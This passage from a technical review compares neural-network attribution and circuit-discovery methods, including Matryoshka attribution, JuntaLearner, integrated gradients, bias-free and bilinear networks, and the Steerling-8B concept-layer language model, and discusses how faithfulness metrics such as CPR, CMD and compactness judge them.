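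Their tables also list a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2. The same circuits could not give both figures, because a curve with an average height of 1.85 must be at least 0.85 from 1 on average. The figures must therefore come from different circuits built from the same scores, probably by ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

By September 2026, Arora and colleagues had taken first place with an edge-level version of Matryoshka attribution. Its average CPR on the private test was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across the combinations. By the same argument as before, its circuits would have a CMD of at least about 4.6. They favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does, so they describe its normal behaviour poorly, though the ranking may still identify which edges help.

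### One protocol for many methods

Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking by blending components' values on two inputs, here a prompt and its partner, for random circuit sizes *k*. The weight of each component in the blend is

sigmoid(score + *c*)

where *c* is the number that makes the weights add up to *k*. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 when *k* is 1, and 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41 when *k* is 2. Every weight grows with *k*, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones like Russian dolls. The method then adjusts the scores to raise *m*, the same quantity that CPR measures.

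Arora and colleagues also tuned and retested other methods on the benchmark's 12 combinations. The table shows average results on the validation prompts when the methods score whole attention heads, MLP layers and the input. The last column shows the number of passes through the model for each task.

| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 backward |
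| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 backward |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 backward |
| Replacing one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| Restoring one component at a time | 0.28 | 0.06 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| Learned mask (node pruning) | 1.35 | 0.36 | 3,000 backward |
| Learned mask (differentiable binary masking) | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 backward |
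| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 backward |

On the public test prompts, Matryoshka attribution had a significantly higher CPR than every other method. The next best method, learning a separate mask for each circuit size, scored 0.21 lower on average and took about 50 times as much compute. Most of Matryoshka attribution's scores varied little between training runs, except on the harder ARC questions with Llama, where three runs had an average CPR of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

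Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. Integrated gradients scored 0.82 with the five steps the benchmark's version uses, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. This version of RelP, a relevance method, freezes the attention weights and averaged 0.72. Letting ordinary gradients flow through the queries and keys raised its average to 0.85. AttnLRP, another relevance method, also passes credit through the queries and keys but splits it with half rules, and it scored 1.32.

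The rankings from Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods differed mainly on MLP layers, and much less on attention heads. In tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, attribution patching had also been least accurate on MLP outputs.

RelP looks much better in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which tested it on the same benchmark's Llama tasks. Compared with methods from the original benchmark paper, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2026 test used CMD instead of CPR, measured circuit size in edges, and used a different implementation.

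### Two criticisms of CPR

Arora and colleagues themselves object to CPR on two grounds. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others, as in the overshooting example. Large circuits also dominate the area, because sizes between 50% and 100% of the model take up half of the horizontal axis, while sizes below 1% take up less than a hundredth. A random order scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 over the last half of the axis. Gradient times input scored exactly 0.25 on IOI in three of the four models, so its ranking there was no better than chance.

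Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct answer's logit exceeds the partner answer's. Accuracy can't rise above 1, so overshooting earns nothing. Compactness then averages accuracy over the logarithm of circuit size, which gives the step from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the step from 10% to 100%:

compactness = Σ (log *k*ᵢ₊₁ − log *k*ᵢ) × (accuracy at *k*ᵢ + accuracy at *k*ᵢ₊₁)/2, divided by (log of the largest *k* − log of the smallest)

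If circuits in the three example rankings answer all prompts correctly at a faithfulness of 1 or more and none correctly at a faithfulness of 0, the rankings have a compactness of 0.72 for the small faithful circuit, 0.38 for the late overshoot and 0.05 for the random order.

By this measure, Matryoshka attribution's advantage over ten-step integrated gradients nearly disappears (0.48 to 0.47). For edges, the default version scored lower than EAP-IG (0.83 to about 0.93), even though its average CPR was higher (6.59 to 1.56). A version that samples small circuit sizes more often during training reached about 0.92, with a slightly lower CPR of 6.29. Compactness also has a weakness, because it ignores any change too small to reverse an answer.

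### Why single effects can give poor circuits

Ranking components by their exact individual effects can still produce poor sets. Suppose a model outputs 5 if component A or component B is present, plus 1 if component C is present, so the full model outputs 6.

| Ranking | Order | Output with one kept | Output with two kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each from the full model | C, then A and B tied | 1 | 6 |
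| Effect of restoring each to the empty model | A and B tied, then C | 5 | 5 |
| Best set of each size | A, C, B | 5 | 6 |

Removal gives A and B no credit, as in the saturation example. Restoration gives both full credit, which wastes the second place on a duplicate. A method that optimises sets can learn to keep either A or B, and then C.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are an example from a trained model. They take over from the "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name to the output. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching the name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, while patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. They then repeated the measurement while sometimes holding later heads at their original values, so that those heads couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which heads to hold, the name movers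 had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. They compared it with other methods on 15 combinations of model and task using three measures:

- **Faithfulness**, as in MIB.
- **Kill** is the damage to the task from patching the circuit itself, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate head.
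- **Net** is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. If patching a circuit does 90% of the possible damage to its own task and an average of 10% to the others, net is 0.8.

The table gives averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, with no extra credit for values above 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
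| Patching one head at a time, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Patching one head at a time, ranked by absolute effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by signed score | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Ranking heads by signed effect instead of absolute effect helped more than optimising sets did. Interactions may therefore matter less in practice than the A, B and C example suggests, at least for attention heads on these tasks. Part of the gap between Matryoshka attribution and single interventions on MIB probably comes from training on the benchmark's own measure. However, JuntaLearner was faster than exact patching on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, taking 14–16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes.

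Each learned method did best on the measure closest to its training objective. Matryoshka attribution trains by replacing everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness measure does, while JuntaLearner trains by replacing the circuit, as the kill measure does. On MIB, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that Matryoshka attribution's higher CPR came mostly from overshoot. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. But the faithfulness of the Matryoshka circuits rose earlier as the circuits grew, so they did better when small circuits counted more.

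### The replacement value

All these scores also depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the ablated components. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that seemingly minor changes to the ablation can greatly change the measured faithfulness of a published circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for comparing such tests, draws on that work to warn that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

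The replacement partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. MIB's partner prompts for IOI have the same structure as the originals, so the replaced components still carry the information that the next word should be a name, and the circuit only has to supply the correct one. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to supply that information too, so a circuit that was sufficient with partner prompts could fail.

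As in the fly network, scores designed for one kind of replacement value can do worse when the test uses another. MIB's tests use values from the partner prompt. In Arad and colleagues' results, edge attribution patching designed for these values had a higher CPR than the version designed for mean values in 9 of 11 columns. On IOI in GPT-2, for example, the CPRs were 1.20 and 0.29. The mean version had the higher CPR only on IOI in Qwen (0.71 to 0.26) and IOI in Llama (0.98 to 0.85). On CMD, the partner-prompt version was better in all 11 columns.

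## Can a model be built so that its closed-form attribution is faithful?

Developers trained most of the models in these tests only for performance, so attribution methods had to handle whatever nonlinearity resulted. Developers can instead restrict the architecture so that an exact attribution formula exists, or train the model with the interventions whose effects the scores should predict. Researchers have tried these approaches with image classifiers that have no bias terms, transformers whose MLP layers only multiply linear functions, and a language model that builds its predictions from labelled concepts.

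### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its whole input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so *F*(α*x*) = α*F*(*x*). Differentiating both sides with respect to *x*ᵢ and cancelling α gives the first line below. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere between zero and the input, which gives the second line.

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at α*x* = ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*

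IGᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline therefore equal gradient times input, so one gradient computation gives complete scores. Freezing the ReLU gates gives the same scores. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) also proves a version for functions whose output scales by α^*k* when the input is scaled by α. For these functions, integrated gradients equal gradient times input divided by *k*.

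They trained three image classifiers, each with and without bias terms, on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

| Model | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference, with biases | Difference, without |
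|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases cost at most 1.44 percentage points. The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral numerically.

To test the scores, Hesse and colleagues blurred the least important pixels first and measured how high the correct logit stayed. On the bias-free AlexNet, attribution from one gradient scored 7.38, the same as integrated gradients with 128 gradients, while a random order scored 3.81. Integrated gradients scored 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet, and they also did slightly better on the other three measures than on the bias-free version. Removing the biases therefore greatly reduced the computation needed for good scores but did not improve the scores themselves.

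The saving matters most when a developer uses attributions during training, for example to penalise reliance on unwanted features. In a test on medical data, expected gradients needed about 32 reference samples to match the single gradient. With that many samples, training a ResNet-50 would take about 130 times as long.

The scores exactly predict the effect of one kind of intervention, scaling all the inputs together. Dividing each score by *x*ᵢ also gives the gradient. Models A and B in the discussion of the impossibility theorem had the same scores but different gradients, which can't happen in this restricted class when the inputs are nonzero.

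However, the scores can still misstate the effect of removing a single input, as in the earlier example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which a bias-free network can compute as *x*₁ − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The design also requires a zero baseline, so inputs equal to zero still get no credit. Many open language models lack biases, but they don't qualify because normalisation stops the outputs of their layers from growing with the input.

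### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer, like those in Llama models, but without the nonlinear function on the gate, so each neuron computes (*w* · *x*)(*v* · *x*), the product of two linear functions of its input. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a way to split such layers into eigenvectors. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on image classifiers and language models.

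The layer's output along any chosen direction is a quadratic form, *x*ᵀ*Qx*, where the weights alone determine the symmetric matrix *Q*. If *v*ᵢ are the eigenvectors of *Q*, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ are its eigenvalues, then

*x*ᵀ*Qx* = λ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)² + …

For the product *x*₁*x*₂, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. At (2, 3) the two contributions are

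½ × (5/√2)² − ½ × (−1/√2)² = 6.25 − 0.25 = 6

These scores exactly predict the effect of removing a direction from the input. Removing the first direction leaves (−0.5, 0.5), whose product is −0.25, and removing the second leaves (2.5, 2.5), whose product is 6.25. The eigenvectors don't interact, so the scores also predict the effect of removing several together.

The split doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between *x*₁ and *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to zero changes the two contributions to 2.25 and −2.25, so neither can be assigned to a single input.

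Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvectors most thoroughly on small classifiers of handwritten digits:

- **Truncation.** Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.
- **Consistency.** The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.
- **A known answer.** They trained a classifier to detect images that resembled a particular "1" or its negative. One eigenvector dominated, and it computed this similarity. The classifier needed biases to learn the threshold.
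- **Adversarial masks.** They used the eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, should make the model see a chosen digit. The patterns reduced accuracy far more than shuffled versions did, and the errors moved towards the chosen digit.

The strongest evidence for attribution from weights is that the masks had the predicted effect on the model's answers, even though the researchers built them without running it.

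The evidence from language models is weaker. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the circuit's "not good" feature.

Across three language models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most sparse autoencoder features, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The result depended heavily on how long the autoencoder had trained. For one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell by only about 10%. These correlations show that a few directions approximate a layer's output on ordinary text, but they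 don't measure how removing the other directions would affect the model's predictions.

Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. A bilinear transformer of about 30 million parameters reached a loss of 1.337. SwiGLU, the usual gated design, reached 1.321 with the same amount of data and 1.336 with the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates during 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

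The larger limitation is that the formula covers only one layer. The output of two stacked bilinear layers contains products of four inputs, which a matrix can't represent, and attention and normalisation add more nonlinearities. The analyst also needs meaningful output directions to decompose. In deep models these come from sparse autoencoders, so the method still depends on data. Nothing guarantees that each eigenvector has a single meaning.

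### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, to satisfy their own conditions for faithfulness. As a diffusion model, it learns to fill in masked tokens. It works through the text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order.

Between the last transformer layer and the unembedding, a concept module splits the final vector *h* into three parts:

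*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The first two parts are weighted sums of learned vectors, one for each concept. There are 33,732 known concepts, which have human-readable labels, and 101,196 unknown ones, which the model learns without labels. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a token. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

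The concepts get their meaning from training. An automated pipeline labelled the training text with the known concepts, and the model learned to predict those labels. Other training objectives pushed the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones missed, without duplicating them. The developers also randomly dropped the remainder so that the model would rely on it less.

The exact split by itself does little to guarantee that the attribution is faithful, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Suppose *h* is (4, 3), the known concepts supply (3, 0), the unknown ones supply (0, 2) and the remainder is (1, 1). If the unembedding vector for a token is (2, 1), the contributions are 6, 2 and 3. These add up to the logit of 11, but they would do so even if the concept vectors were random.

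The prediction for an edit also depends on how one performs it. Deleting the known part and holding the others fixed lowers the logit by exactly 6. But if the module recomputed the remainder after the deletion, the remainder would become (4, 1) and the logit would stay at 11.

The share of each logit that passes through concepts is more informative. Measured by absolute size, it averaged 88% in the base model and 89% after instruction tuning. This includes the unknown concepts, so the share that a person could read from the labels is smaller. Removing the part that bypasses concepts would raise the share to 100%, but in a trial with a smaller model it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, from about 36% to 31%.

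A label may also describe its concept incompletely. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score would be numerically correct but would mislead a reader. Their measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction tuning, so it became less clear how much credit belonged to each.

The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but used 2 to 16 times as much compute. None of them is a copy of Steerling-8B without the concept module, so this comparison can't isolate how much the module lowers benchmark scores.

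Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that it adds a small, fixed offset to the scaling trend rather than a loss in performance that grows with scale. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. It therefore affects small models most, which makes its effect on larger ones harder to extrapolate.

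### Interventions beyond the training

Steerling-8B scores input tokens with integrated gradients, so this part of its attribution is not closed-form. The baseline is the embedding of the mask token, which is a normal input for this model. The intermediate points on the path are less natural because they blend a token's embedding with the mask's, and training never included such blends.

Even with a valid baseline, the scores can misstate the effect of masking one token if all tokens move along the path together, as in the saturation and product examples. If only one token moves, its score equals the effect of masking it, but a single extra forward pass would give the same number. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability metrics during training, none of which compares predicted with measured masking effects.

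Scores relative to a mask don't necessarily predict the effect of replacing one word with another, even though both prompts are ordinary text. The fly network showed the same limitation for other replacement values.

Concept edits directly test whether exactness for one intervention carries over to another. The logit formula is exact for edits inside the concept module. To steer the model's writing, Madsen and colleagues instead add a concept's vector to the residual stream at earlier layers, so the later layers must process it. They first tried this after pretraining, when the logit formula was already exact but the model had not been trained with such additions. About a third of the less frequent concepts failed to activate at any strength.

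They then added four short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating and expressing them. A language model scored the results for 72 concepts from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and on how well the text read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
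| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The further training also changed the data and several other settings, so it can't show what the injections contributed. In a shorter experiment that isolated them, adding the steering phases raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244 but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139, with little change on the general benchmarks. Training on an intervention can therefore make the model handle it better. But the scores measure whether the concept appears in readable text, so they don't establish that the concept's attribution predicts how much the output will change.
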